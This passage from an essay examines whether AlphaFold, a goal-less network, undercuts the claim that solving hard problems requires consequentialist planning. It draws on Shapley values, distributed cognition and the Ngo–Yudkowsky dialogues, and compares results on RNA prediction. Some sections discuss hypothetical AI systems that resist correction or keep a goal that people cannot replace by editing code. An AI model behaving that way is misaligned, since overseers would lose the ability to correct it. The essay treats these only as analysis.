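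In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to avoid this. In his method, the contributors arrive one at a time, and each gets the points it adds on arrival. A contributor's average over all possible orders of arrival is called its Shapley value.

With two contributors there are only two orders. If the groundwork comes first, it adds 40 and the network then adds 50. If the network comes first, it adds nothing and the groundwork then adds 90. The averages are

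groundwork = (40 + 90) / 2 = 65

network = (50 + 0) / 2 = 25

These shares add up to the total, 90. Shapley showed that his rule is the only one that meets four reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Two contributors that always make the same difference must get the same share. A contributor that never makes any difference must get nothing. If the total is the sum of two scores, each contributor's share must be the sum of its shares in the two.

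On this calculation, the groundwork deserves about 72 per cent of the credit. But the figure changes a lot with assumptions that have little to do with the network itself:

| Assumption | Groundwork | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 65 | 25 |
| Only the historical order counts | 40 | 50 |
| Older methods score 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Older methods score 0 | 45 | 45 |

The groundwork had to come first, because a network can't be trained without data. Yet the Shapley value gives half the weight to the impossible order, in which the trained network comes first. If we count only the actual order, the network gets the larger share.

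The third row shows that the network's share depends on how well older methods perform. If they had already reached 80, the network would get only 5 points, even though its predictions would be the same. The last row could describe a biologist who needs a structure accurate enough to replace an experiment. A prediction that scores 40 is no use to her, so the older methods effectively score 0 and the credit is split equally. Lenat's remark that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone also leads to an equal split.

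The split also depends on how the contributors are listed. So far "the network" has included the engineers' design work, which the human-pipeline reply counts as human. Suppose we separate the design from the training, and assume that the network needs both. There are now three contributors and six possible orders. The groundwork adds 40 points in the four orders where it comes first or second and 90 in the two where it comes last, so it gets (4 × 40 + 2 × 90) / 6, or about 56.7. The design adds 50 in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the others, so it gets about 16.7, as does the training. People now get about 73 points instead of 65, although the only change was to list the engineers' work separately.

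### Credit and goals

Estimates like these can still rule out some exaggerated claims. If older methods still score 40 with the same groundwork, the network did more than repackage others' work. If the network scores 0 without data, it did not solve the problem alone. The actual evidence on AlphaFold supports both conclusions, whatever the exact shares are.

But the calculation uses only the scores. It would give the groundwork 65 points whether people had planned it carefully or found it by accident. So a large human share does not by itself show that the human contribution was the goal-directed part.

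AlphaFold relies on patterns of matching mutations in its sequence data. Researchers collected the sequences, but mutation and natural selection produced the patterns without any planning. Any reasonable division of credit would give a good deal of it to these matching mutations.

A clearly goal-directed contribution can also receive a small share of the credit. Hassabis chose protein structure as a problem for AI, but by one estimate, other groups would have reached the same accuracy five or six years later. If so, his choice made little difference over a few decades to what biologists could predict, and a calculation based only on the final level of accuracy would give him almost no credit for it.

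## Can a research effort pursue a goal that its most capable part lacks?

Hassabis had a goal when he chose protein structure as a problem for DeepMind, but the network that solved it had none. Explaining AlphaFold's success by human direction means treating him and the network as parts of one system, so that his planning counts for the network too. Researchers who study distributed cognition, or thinking done jointly by several people and their instruments, have argued for decades about when this makes sense.

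### A crew finds its position

In November 1980 Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who worked for the US Navy, spent most of a day on the navigation bridge of a ship bound for Seattle. What he saw there led him to study navigation teams at sea. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats the whole team, rather than the navigator, as the system that computes the ship's position.

On the open sea, one person can work out a ship's position. Near a port, the crew must update the position every few minutes, which is too often for one person to do all the work. Sailors on each side of the ship look at landmarks through telescopic sights, read each one's direction in degrees and report it to the pilothouse, where a plotter draws a line on the chart through each landmark in the reported direction. The ship must lie on every line, so it is where the lines cross.

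Two lines are enough to fix a ship's position, but Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that crews use three to expose mistakes. Suppose a lighthouse lies due north and a chimney due east. The plotter draws a line south from the lighthouse and another west from the chimney. On the chart, a water tower is two miles north and two miles east of the point where they cross, so its bearing should be 045 degrees. If a sailor swaps two digits and reports 054, the third line cuts the other two about 0.55 and 0.75 miles from that point. The plotter sees a large triangle instead of a tiny one and knows something is wrong.

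On the ships that Seifert and Hutchins observed, team members made surprisingly many errors, but the teams caught and corrected nearly all of them. The teams were therefore much more reliable than their members. Hutchins argues more generally that a group can have cognitive abilities that nobody could predict from knowing its members.

The sailor at the sight can do the job without thinking about the port. Seifert and Hutchins write that these observers often act as "meter readers", who report three digits without considering what direction they stand for. So a crew can bring a ship safely into harbour even though some of its members give no thought to the harbour, and the whole claim depends on this kind of arrangement being possible.

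But the sailor using the sight has the easiest job on the team. Novices start there and move on to plotting as they gain experience. AlphaFold, by contrast, did the step that nobody else could do. Hutchins's ships show that a system with a goal can have simple parts that work without regard to it, but they don't show how capable such a part could be.

They also show that a group can solve a problem without planning the solution. An important piece of navigation equipment failed while one large ship was entering a harbour. After a rather chaotic period, the team settled into a new division of labour as good as a designer could have hoped for. Hutchins (1991) argues in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that individuals had simply adapted to the demands in front of them, and that the organisation found the solution before any of its members did. The Protein Data Bank grew similarly, as people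 with their own aims gradually filled an archive that suited a neural network.

### Who knows the result?

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina took the idea further in her 1999 study of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Its large experiments involved several hundred people for several years and produced results that no individual or small group could have obtained. She concluded that the experiment had replaced the individual physicist as the "epistemic subject", or knower. She even suggested that the stories physicists tell each other about their work give an experiment a sort of consciousness. But she thought the individual scientist was still the knower in molecular biology.

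The philosopher Ronald Giere agreed that people and machines at CERN produce knowledge together, but rejected the idea of a collective knower. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, he argues that Knorr Cetina looked for one because she assumed that new knowledge must always have a knower. He thought physicists could just say that the experiments indicate a certain result, which individuals can then learn. He also thought she had overlooked distributed cognition in molecular biology, since even one person working with one instrument can be a distributed cognitive system.

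Giere attributed goals and choices to the people in a research system, not to their instruments. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, Giere (2003) concludes that the agency in a system like the Hubble Space Telescope "remains simply human agency as ordinarily conceived". The philosopher Krist Vaesen objected that this version of distributed cognition still had all the marks of individual cognition. Giere answered in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* that scientific thinking extends beyond people but still centres on them.

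This is close to the human-pipeline reply, but it falls short of the whole claim, which says that a planner has to be there. Giere suggests that every existing cognitive system has a human somewhere in it, but he was describing the systems of his day, well before AlphaFold. He also saw no reason why cognition could not occur where there are no minds.

He also needed a way to say where a cognitive system ends. A particle accelerator at Indiana University ran on electricity from coal, and he did not want to count the coal mines as part of the system. He decided to include whatever affects the particular result and leave out whatever merely makes it possible to get any result. By this test, the system that predicted protein structures included the Protein Data Bank but not the power supply at DeepMind's data centre. A biologist who sequenced a soil bacterium and had never heard of structure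 prediction was also part of the system, without sharing its goal, if the sequence ended up in one of AlphaFold's alignments.

Daria Zakharova, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, goes further than Giere in separating knowledge from individual minds. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, starts from three claims that each seem plausible:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
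2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way to get at it.

If AlphaFold relies on an implicit theory of folding that nobody can extract, we must reject one of the three. Zakharova rejects the third. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise. He counts something as scientific knowledge if it can take the form of a statement, science has ways of filtering out falsehoods, and people or institutions use it in further work. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's predictions meet these conditions because researchers have tested the system's reliability and build on its output. She thinks the implicit theory meets them too.

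A weak point in the argument is her assumption that the theory exists. AlphaFold's failures on fold-switching proteins suggest that the network may have no such theory. In that case, her second claim would disqualify the predictions.

It seems easier to relax that claim and accept a prediction because the method has a good record. Zakharova objects by comparing this to a lottery. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still does not know that her own ticket will lose. But the odds are the same for every ticket, whereas AlphaFold estimates its accuracy for each part of each protein. A biologist can use those estimates to decide which parts of a structure to rely on.

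Even if Zakharova is right, a community can possess knowledge in this sense without having a goal. On Bird's account, a library book can hold scientific knowledge even if nobody is reading it. Having a goal requires more, because something has to change course when the goal gets harder to reach.

### When is a group an agent?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have worked out conditions for a group to count as an agent. Pettit begins with a simple robot. To be an agent, it must have goals, form representations of its surroundings, and use those representations to pursue its goals as circumstances change. A group is an agent if its members have organised themselves so that the group does the same. People on a beach who work together to rescue one swimmer don't qualify, because they share a single goal in a fairly fixed situation and have no means of pursuing that goal, or any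 other, in different situations. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List points out that companies and AI systems raise similar moral questions because both can be goal-directed agents that are not human.

DeepMind passes this test. It wanted accurate predictions, and when its first AlphaFold fell short in 2018, it built a very different system. CASP's organisers pass too, since they chose harder proteins once AlphaFold had made the old kind too easy to predict.

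The wider community of crystallographers, gene sequencers, funders and predictors is a harder case. Many of its members wanted structure prediction to work, and CASP gave them a shared measure of their progress. But nobody could use it to direct the whole community, and even the Protein Structure Initiative was only one programme among many. If the predictors needed more RNA structures, they could not tell a crystallographer to put aside an HIV enzyme and work on those instead.

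A defender of the whole claim might answer that the community would eventually have succeeded without DeepMind. The community might therefore meet Jenner and Treutlein's looser definition, which counts a system as goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective. But a group can be reliable simply because it has many members. If a hundred prospectors search a valley separately, one of them will probably find the gold even if half go home. Each prospector has a goal, but the hundred together are not another agent looking for gold.

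A research group can pursue a goal that its most capable part lacks. DeepMind pursued accurate prediction even though its most capable part, the trained network, did not.

### Who held which part of agency?

Agency has at least four parts: goals, awareness of the situation, planning and the ability to act. A person making tea usually has all four, but different people or systems can also supply them. When a patient asks a doctor for advice, the patient supplies the goal of getting better, the doctor works out what is wrong and how to treat it, and the patient takes the pills. Some AI researchers want to keep these parts separate, and with AlphaFold they were separate from the beginning.

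| Part of agency | While DeepMind built AlphaFold | When a laboratory uses a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | DeepMind's leaders and engineers | The biologists |
| Awareness of the situation | The engineers, who knew the archives, the test and the rival methods | The biologists, with AlphaFold supplying the protein's shape |
| Planning | The leaders and engineers | The biologists, sometimes with design software |
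| Ability to act | DeepMind's staff, money and computers | The laboratory's staff, money and equipment |

AlphaFold appears in only one place in the table. During the project, people were trying to make it. Afterwards, it gave biologists information about one feature of their situation, the shape of a molecule.

The information AlphaFold provides had been out of reach for half a century, so awareness of the situation can be the hardest part of a task. In the dialogue about curing cancer, however, the hard part is finding a plan that works. AlphaFold is like a very good road map of a place that nobody had managed to survey. A map describes the roads but, unlike a satellite navigation system, doesn't choose a route.

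The table makes the division look tidier than it is. A good description can make planning much easier. For example, a biologist who learns that a protein has a deep pocket on its surface may see at once that a drug could fit there, though she would still need a reason to want the drug.

### Retyping a DNA sequence

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a planner that only writes its plans down for people, Yudkowsky gave the example of a superintelligence that designs nanomachines for a laboratory to build from proteins. The AI could send the proteins' DNA sequence straight to the laboratory, or a person could read the sequence and retype it into an email. Yudkowsky saw no obvious difference in safety between the two and expected Ngo to agree. He asked where the safety of a system that only writes plans was supposed to come from.

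The example is persuasive because the person sees everything that happens but has no control over it. She could check every letter for typing errors and still not know what the molecules will do.

Soares noted that some readers would object that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the difference was small because one extra line of code could connect the planner to the world. He thought the danger depends on how much work it takes to find the plan. He joked that he could safely build a program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world, since that plan takes no work to find, but the program would be useless.

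We can tell whether people are directing a component or only relaying its output by imagining that they had different aims but the output stayed the same. If the retyper hoped for a malaria drug instead of a cancer drug, the laboratory would still receive the same sequence and make the same molecules. Her aims affect only whether she sends the email. But if three biologists had the same AlphaFold structure of a bacterial enzyme, their aims would determine what they did with it. One might look for an antibiotic that blocks the enzyme, another might study how it evolved, and a third might alter it to break down plastic.

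Directing a component also requires being able to notice when it goes wrong. According to Seifert and Hutchins, a person can catch an error only with access to it, enough knowledge to expect something else, attention, and a suitable perspective. The retyper has access but lacks the knowledge. AlphaFold's users are better placed to catch errors because they have its confidence estimates and often know something about the protein from other experiments.

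People who could catch an error may still let it through. The sailors at the sights knew what their numbers were for and could have recognised an implausible direction, but often missed such errors because they were thinking only of digits. Seifert and Hutchins proposed giving them a display of the full circle of directions as a reminder. Biologists can fall into the same habit. Zakharova writes that most scientists who use AlphaFold go on to further modelling without first testing the structure. She gives no figures, but AlphaFold's database holds more than 200 million predictions, so experimenters could check only a tiny fraction.

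Zakharova's main example is a project to find a drug that blocks an enzyme called CDK20. Researchers used AlphaFold's predicted structure of the enzyme, and a program called Chemistry42 generated molecules to fit it. Only later did the researchers test a selection of those molecules in the laboratory. Zakharova concludes that AlphaFold's internal mechanism effectively drives decisions about where the research goes.

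This is true in the sense that a different structure would have led to different molecules. A mountain range affects the route of a road in the same way, though it has no goal for the road. A wrong prediction can waste a laboratory's time, but the network did not make the error in order to steer the research. So AlphaFold's users often pass on its description of a protein without checking it, while they direct the project that depends on that description.

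Chemistry42 is closer to Yudkowsky's example, because a program that designs drugs has to select molecules by their predicted effects. A chemist who makes whichever molecule tops the list without knowing why does much the same job as the retyper. But she can test the molecule before anyone takes it, and the program has searched only for molecules that would work as drugs, which is a much narrower task than designing machines that could act in the open world.

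Human involvement therefore makes a difference when people can understand an output, test it or use it for their own purposes. Someone who copies out a finished design does none of these. But AlphaFold's lack of goals does not depend on its users. If a company connected AlphaFold to an automated laboratory, the network would still only describe molecules, and whatever chose the experiments would do the planning.

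## Does placing the goals in people save the thesis or give it up?

Defenders and critics of the consequentialism thesis can agree that DeepMind's staff did the planning and that a network without goals did the step nobody else could do. Defenders say the thesis survives because the project needed planners and had them, while critics reply that defenders who say this have admitted that the machine didn't need to plan.

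### The argument for rescue

The defender's argument has five steps:

1. A hard problem is a search for something that will have good results in a complicated world.
2. To solve it, somebody or something has to select by results.
3. Predicting protein structures accurately was a hard problem.
4. People did the selecting when they chose the problem, set up the test and replaced a design that had fallen short.
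5. AlphaFold's success therefore came from consequentialist work, and the thesis stands.

Step 2 rests on Yudkowsky's view that the work itself is consequentialist, regardless of what does it. In his dialogue with Ngo, he said he had formed this view partly by writing a story about time travel. In the story, events turn out in whatever way keeps history consistent. The people who built the time machine die because otherwise they would have stopped the journey, though nothing in the story wants them dead. If selection by results can happen without any mind, it seems natural to look for it in the whole process that led to AlphaFold.

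But Yudkowsky also made a claim about what is inside the thing doing the work. He told Ngo that people's actions succeed because, and only to the extent that, structures inside them roughly approximate consequentialism. The same claim looks false of AlphaFold's network.

The argument also uses "work" for both predicting a protein's structure from its sequence and creating a program that can do this. Step 3 is about prediction, which made AlphaFold famous, while the planning in step 4 went into creating the program. A locksmith plans when she cuts a key, but her planning doesn't show that opening a lock takes planning. The thesis was interesting because it seemed to imply that anything able to do a job as hard as structure prediction must itself plan.

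Yudkowsky did sometimes treat AlphaFold as an achievement of its makers. In a group chat in early September 2021, he said that a new research organisation had not yet shown the skill at developing AI that GPT-3 had required, "let alone AlphaFold 2". The remark fits the defender's view, but it leaves open what AlphaFold had to be like inside.

### The argument for concession

The critic's argument also has five steps:

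1. The thesis matters because of what it implies about very capable machines, such as that they will have reasons to resist correction.
2. A machine has those reasons only if it selects its outputs by where they lead.
3. AlphaFold's network did the step that had defeated people, and did not select in this way.
4. Anyone who gives the human-pipeline reply accepts this, since the reply puts the planning in people.
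5. A machine can therefore do the hardest step of a research project without the property that made the thesis worrying.

A defender could attack step 2 with Yudkowsky's view that a strong plan is dangerous whatever produced it, but AlphaFold doesn't output plans.

Step 5 is easier to dispute, because what people find hardest may not be what takes the most thought. A calculator can multiply two 100-digit numbers in a second, which no person can do, but this refutes no serious theory of intelligence. Structure prediction is a better example than arithmetic because nobody could write down the rules in advance. As a single example, it is enough to refute a claim about every capable component, but it doesn't establish that other hard steps will be like it.

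The two arguments have different effects on the three readings of the thesis:

| Reading | Argument for rescue | Argument for concession |
|---|---|---|
| Part claim: every highly capable component plans | Abandons it | Refutes it |
| Whole claim: something in the pipeline plans | Saves it | Leaves it standing |
| Replacement claim: an AI that takes over from people plans | Gives it no support | Leaves it open |

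Both sides are partly right. But the whole claim implies nothing about a machine as long as people do the planning. A defender who wants to keep the warning about machines therefore has to rely on the replacement claim, which AlphaFold can't support.

### Does the whole claim exclude anything?

People made every AI that exists, just as they made every sewing machine and every bridge. If the thesis requires only that someone behind an invention was planning, no invention could contradict it.

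Suppose a scientist gives the whole claim a 50 per cent chance before she looks at AlphaFold. She then asks how likely she would be to find human planners behind the program if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The answer is 100 per cent both times, since people build all AIs. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (1 / 1)

and she has learned nothing. She would learn nothing from a network that cured Alzheimer's disease either, if people had trained it.

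The claim can only exclude hard results that have no people behind them. Evolution produced proteins, the eye and the brain without forecasting anything. Yudkowsky classified it inconsistently. He told Ngo that evolution and human intelligence had been his first two examples of strongly consequentialist optimisation, but elsewhere in the same dialogue he called evolution's method "pseudo-consequentialist".

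If evolution counts as consequentialist, so does any process that keeps whatever works, including the training procedure that set AlphaFold's parameters. The claim would then be true of AlphaFold even without the people, but it would be nearly trivial. If consequentialist cognition must involve predicting outcomes, evolution is a counterexample and the claim is false as it stands.

A defender can limit the claim to results reached quickly. That would exclude evolution, which took billions of years, and it fits Yudkowsky's early definition of intelligence, which was about finding actions efficiently. But the immune system is still a problem for this narrower claim. Within weeks, it can produce antibodies that fit a virus it has never encountered, by varying them at random and multiplying the ones that bind best.

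A better answer to the charge of triviality is to compare how much people contribute to different systems. The designers of a pocket calculator work out every rule in advance and leave it nothing to discover. AlphaFold's designers let the network learn its rules in training, but people supplied known protein structures for it to learn from and decided what counted as a good answer. If human planning matters, a system that gets less of it should either do worse or do some planning of its own. This version of the thesis would be false if a system solved hard problems with little human help and no planning of its own.

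### The dispute over testing

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They criticize the claim that AIs trained by present methods will have preferences very unlike ours. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. They have a stake in the answer, since they wrote for the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

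They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. No amount of friendliness would rule this out, but without specific evidence the suspicion is silly. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate today's language models, and that whenever new evidence seemed to go against the pair's theory, the two said it had always allowed for that evidence.

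Barnett and colleagues' essay also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader objected to the demand for only empirical evidence. The reader has a point, since a good argument can justify a belief before there are any data. But the consequentialism thesis is partly about what training will produce, and there are now many trained systems to examine.

In another exchange about Barnett's complaint, a defender argued that whether a theory is testable depends on its rival. The defender said that people worried about AI had made risky predictions that set their view apart from the view that AI would be more like a tool than an agent, but that neither they nor those who expected the same agents without a disaster had made any that would distinguish their two views. A critic replied that a theory that allows the sky to be green or not green is empty whatever its rival is.

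The critic's answer applies to the whole claim. The defender's answer also has an awkward consequence, because anyone who takes credit for predicting that AI systems would be agents rather than tools should count AlphaFold as at least one miss.

Ngo raised the same problem in a later conversation in 2021. He asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. In their transcript, Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind", and added that he can't normally predict such things from his view of the future.

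Ngo then looked for an experiment on which he and Yudkowsky would disagree. He imagined a future language model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said that a model could do this with points it had read online and still be unable to do science. He also thought that many published papers contribute nothing to science, so a machine that wrote well-reviewed papers would not impress him either. Ngo said this made such a test harder to find.

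In the earlier dialogue, Yudkowsky had agreed that you can test whether a system has learned only shallow patterns by seeing whether it fails on an example slightly outside its training data. He started to illustrate this with a model that could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a rectangle with those sides. Then he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown that the two abilities were closer than he wanted to say. The test is useful because it can give unwelcome answers like this. In the retraining experiments, AlphaFold's results on it were mixed.

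In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) himself wanted each side in a dispute about how fast AI could improve itself to state formally which models history had already ruled out. A defender of the consequentialism thesis could likewise say in advance which achievements by a machine without goals would count against the thesis.

### What was on record before AlphaFold

A defender who had given the human-pipeline reply before AlphaFold would have a good answer to the charge of explaining its success only after the fact. The 2021 dialogue came too late, since Fortune (2020) reported DeepMind's success on 30 November 2020. Within weeks, Mind Matters' *#1 Smash Hit in AI 2020* (2021) gave a popular form of the reply, crediting the breakthrough to "many years of human creativity".

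Protein folding entered the debate about AI risk much earlier. In a draft chapter dated 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) described a scenario in which an AI that thinks far faster than people solves protein folding and uses custom-made proteins to build molecular machines. He imagined that this might take about a week once the AI could solve the folding problem. The chapter was for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008 (Yudkowsky, 2008). He didn't claim in the scenario that only such an AI could solve folding, but he also didn't predict that a much simpler program would.

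After AlphaFold 2, Yudkowsky recalled that he had said in 2008 that he expected superintelligences to solve protein folding, and pointed out that a system far below that level had now done it. A reader objected that AlphaFold relies on related sequences from other species. Yudkowsky replied that, on a strict view, the program had not solved the full problem, because nobody could enter a chemical task and get back a protein that performs it. AlphaFold only predicts the structure of a protein it is given, and that task would require choosing a protein by its effects.

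Yudkowsky's 2012 exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, comes much closer to the reply. Karnofsky had complained that Yudkowsky's institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but doesn't seek to maximise any quantity.

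Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, partly with the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position of the cube needs at least 20 moves. They took another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. No unaided human brain can do this. People managed it by studying the puzzle's structure and then building a program that worked on it differently and better than they could.

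This is a simple version of the human-pipeline reply, made eight years before AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky also drew a form of the replacement claim from it. He argued that an AI able to improve on humanity's best solutions to the cube would have to do original research and write its own programs, as the people who found those solutions had.

But the cube differs from protein folding in two ways. A program that searches for a short sequence of moves is a planner within its small domain, like a chess engine. Its designers also understood the puzzle well enough to write down the method. The example therefore doesn't cover a network that chose no moves and learned something its designers didn't know.

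In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky also used protein folding as an example of an answer people would have to take on faith. If an AI said that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, people could not work out for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. With AlphaFold they didn't need to, because they could compare its predictions with experiments. Yudkowsky also admitted in the reply that he had not made much progress in saying precisely what people gain when an AI's plans have to pass through a human.

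Arbital's entry on consequentialist cognition, also written before AlphaFold 2, allowed for planners confined to one domain. So several parts of the reply already existed, but none of these texts included the prediction that a network without goals would solve a famous scientific problem that people had prepared for it. Yudkowsky came closer in the later 2021 conversation with Ngo, when he said that before general AI he expected industries that were "mostly human plus one thing that pre-AGI does". That describes AlphaFold well, but he said it a year after the fact.

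### Was the success predictable?

Yudkowsky has also argued that machine learning's success with proteins was no surprise. If he is right, a defender might say that AlphaFold solved an easier problem than people thought and so was never a serious test of the thesis.

The argument grew out of a dispute over the 2008 scenario. Soares told Rutt that critics had said protein folding was the step that even a superintelligence might not manage. They noted that finding a protein's best possible fold is NP-hard, which means roughly that every known method for solving all cases exactly takes time that grows extremely fast with the length of the chain.

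Yudkowsky's side answered that nature doesn't solve NP-hard problems either. A real protein settles into a stable shape that need not be the best one. Soares gave the example of prion diseases, in which a misfolded protein causes others to misfold. So a machine only has to predict what molecules actually do.

Evolution is another reason for optimism, because it improved proteins little by little. It could not have done so if a single mutation usually gave a protein an unrelated shape, as would happen if folding worked like a secure hash, a function used in computer security whose result changes completely when one letter of the input changes. Similar sequences must therefore generally have similar shapes, and a learning program can use such regularities.

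A critic replies that evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so its success doesn't show that anyone could learn the pattern with a realistic amount of computing. It shows only that the proteins that survived evolution fold reliably. These belong to a few thousand families and are a tiny, orderly part of all possible sequences. On this view, AlphaFold succeeded because people had sampled that small part well and training compressed what they had found.

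The critic is right that the evolutionary argument leaves out the data. Someone who accepted it in 2008 could reasonably have concluded that folding was learnable, but not that 170,000 measured structures would be enough, or that a program would succeed by 2020. But the critic goes too far in saying that no one solved the real problem because AlphaFold is bound to fail outside its region. Biologists mostly want to know about the proteins that exist.

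Even if success was predictable, that does little to support the consequentialism thesis. The evolutionary argument implies that something could learn to predict folds, but it doesn't settle whether it would need goals to do so. The argument would help defend the thesis only with a general rule for telling in advance which problems have this kind of regularity. Curing a disease or designing a molecular machine may have more of this regularity than people now suppose, as protein folding did.

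### Two predictions

The human-pipeline reply can still gain support from evidence that nobody had when defenders first gave it, because it makes two testable predictions.

One prediction is that AI without goals will succeed only on problems that people have prepared, by collecting examples or agreeing on how to check an answer. Soares came close to this prediction when he contrasted protein folding with alignment. A network without goals that solved a hard problem with neither kind of preparation would count against it.

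For the test to be fair, someone has to define "prepared" before the network succeeds. The definition could require a precise input and output, a minimum number of solved cases and a way to score new answers. If a defender can wait for each success and then find some helpful data that people happened to have collected, this prediction becomes as empty as the whole claim.

The other prediction is that an AI taking over the preparation will be goal-directed. Rutt suggested to Soares that companies could keep the goals in ordinary software around a language model, where people can read them. Soares agreed that this works for now, but called it a "very transient effect" of AI still being weak. He expected that curing ageing, for example, would need a system that could work out much more for itself.

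People also have practical reasons to hand over more of the work. Yudkowsky noted in 2012 that most software acts without human advice, which is slow and expensive to get. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that even a system built only to answer questions could do better by acting, because it could make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

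Soares said that an AI agent is roughly an ordinary model plus three lines of code that keep reminding it of its goal. Suppose a laboratory writes such a script, and the system chooses experiments until it has the structure it was asked for. By Soares's behavioural definition, the whole system wants the structure, so this prediction comes true almost automatically. Changing the goal in the script halfway through would be a more informative test. If the system starts on the new task, it is goal-directed but people still control the goal. If the model inside keeps working towards the old structure, it has a goal that people cannot replace by editing the code, which is what the thesis's defenders worry about.

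## Does the method work where people have not prepared the ground?

If the human-pipeline reply is right, AI without goals should succeed only on problems that people have prepared. Protein structure prediction had a clearly defined question, many solved structures and a reliable way to score predictions. Other fields lack at least one of these, so comparing them with protein structure prediction gives a rough test of the reply.

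### RNA, with the same organisers and far fewer structures

RNA is the closest comparison with proteins. An RNA molecule is also a chain that folds, though it has four kinds of building block, called nucleotides, instead of twenty. Some RNA molecules speed up chemical reactions or help to control genes, and what they can do often depends on their shape. CASP added RNA in 2022, and it sets and scores the problem much as it does for proteins. But there is far less data for RNA, as structures containing only RNA make up about one per cent of the Protein Data Bank.

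RNA also has a shorter history of blind tests. A separate contest called RNA-Puzzles began around 2011, but by 2021 it had only 22 assessed puzzles and about ten groups that took part regularly (Kryshtafovych, Antczak and colleagues, 2023, *New prediction categories in CASP15*).

In CASP's 2022 round, 42 groups submitted predictions for twelve RNA targets. Two teams of assessors, working independently and using different measures, picked the same four groups as the best. None of the four used deep learning, which relies on many-layered neural networks like AlphaFold. *Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15* (Das, Kretsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the groups that did use it had significantly worse results.

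The 2024 round was larger, with 65 groups and 42 targets that contained RNA or DNA. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025) mainly reports the TM-score, which compares the overall shapes of two molecules on a scale from 0 to 1. Two RNA molecules that score above 0.45 have roughly the same fold. At least one group scored above 0.45 on 21 of the 36 single-molecule targets, but only two of those 21 lacked a similar known structure to use as a template.

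RNA can have a definite shape. When Kretsch and colleagues compared structures of the same RNA that separate laboratories had determined in reasonable detail, the structures agreed with each other at 0.8 or better. Among targets without a very close template, predictions passed 0.8 for just three, all from well-studied families with a fairly good template. Predictors could usually tell which nucleotides pair up, but they had much more trouble with how the paired stretches pack together in three dimensions. Some of the experimenters who had supplied the targets also judged the predictions, and *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers* reports that the predictions were often inaccurate in the parts that matter most for the molecule's function.

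Human experts led again in 2024, when an automatic server running AlphaFold 3 ranked behind twelve other groups on single molecules. But the result does not cleanly compare people with deep learning, because many of the experts used AlphaFold 3 to produce a wide range of candidates and then picked the best by hand. The experts also had information that AlphaFold 3 lacked, since it does not look for templates when it predicts RNA or DNA. Automatic servers had improved too. In earlier contests their predictions were on average worse than the most similar structure already in the archive, but in 2024 they were slightly better.

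The results in the 2024 round also depended on data. One of the two successes without a template was OLE, a long RNA with many known relatives, whose sequences contain evidence about its shape. Four other targets came from the ROOL family, for which nobody had a structure. For one of them, the standard search found 551 related sequences, and the best prediction scored 0.376. For another, the search found only 43, and the best prediction scored 0.284. More sequences seem to have helped, but neither prediction reached 0.45, the threshold for the right fold.

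This fits the experiments in which AlphaFold did worse after training on too few proteins or on proteins that were too similar, since the RNA archive is small and a few well-studied families dominate it.

Before the 2026 round, the Protein Structure Prediction Center wrote that deep learning was usually no better than classical methods for RNA and DNA, and that both failed badly when no related structure was available. It based this partly on a later contest on the website Kaggle, where the best strategy searched for templates and used no deep learning. Miao (2026) similarly comments in *RNA Puzzles*, a set of slides for a talk, that AlphaFold 3 "is not much better".

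According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers*, 103 groups had submitted RNA predictions by June 2026, compared with 42 four years earlier. The first news of the results is about rankings. Mao and Yang report that the Chinese team that won several protein categories also had the best automatic server for complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA. Even the top-ranked prediction for a hard target can be poor.

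Some groups have found partial substitutes for the missing structures. RNAbpFlow, a program from Virginia Tech, needs only an RNA's sequence and a list of which nucleotides pair up. According to 张 (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, it predicted 12 of 14 test molecules correctly, against 8 for AlphaFold 3, although programs that use evolutionary data still do better on larger molecules. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that another team had trained a network called structRFM on about 21 million sequences whose pairings a computer had worked out. If such methods keep improving, RNA prediction may need much less measured data than protein prediction had. People would still have prepared the field by supplying the pairings and the test.

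### Weather, where the records came first

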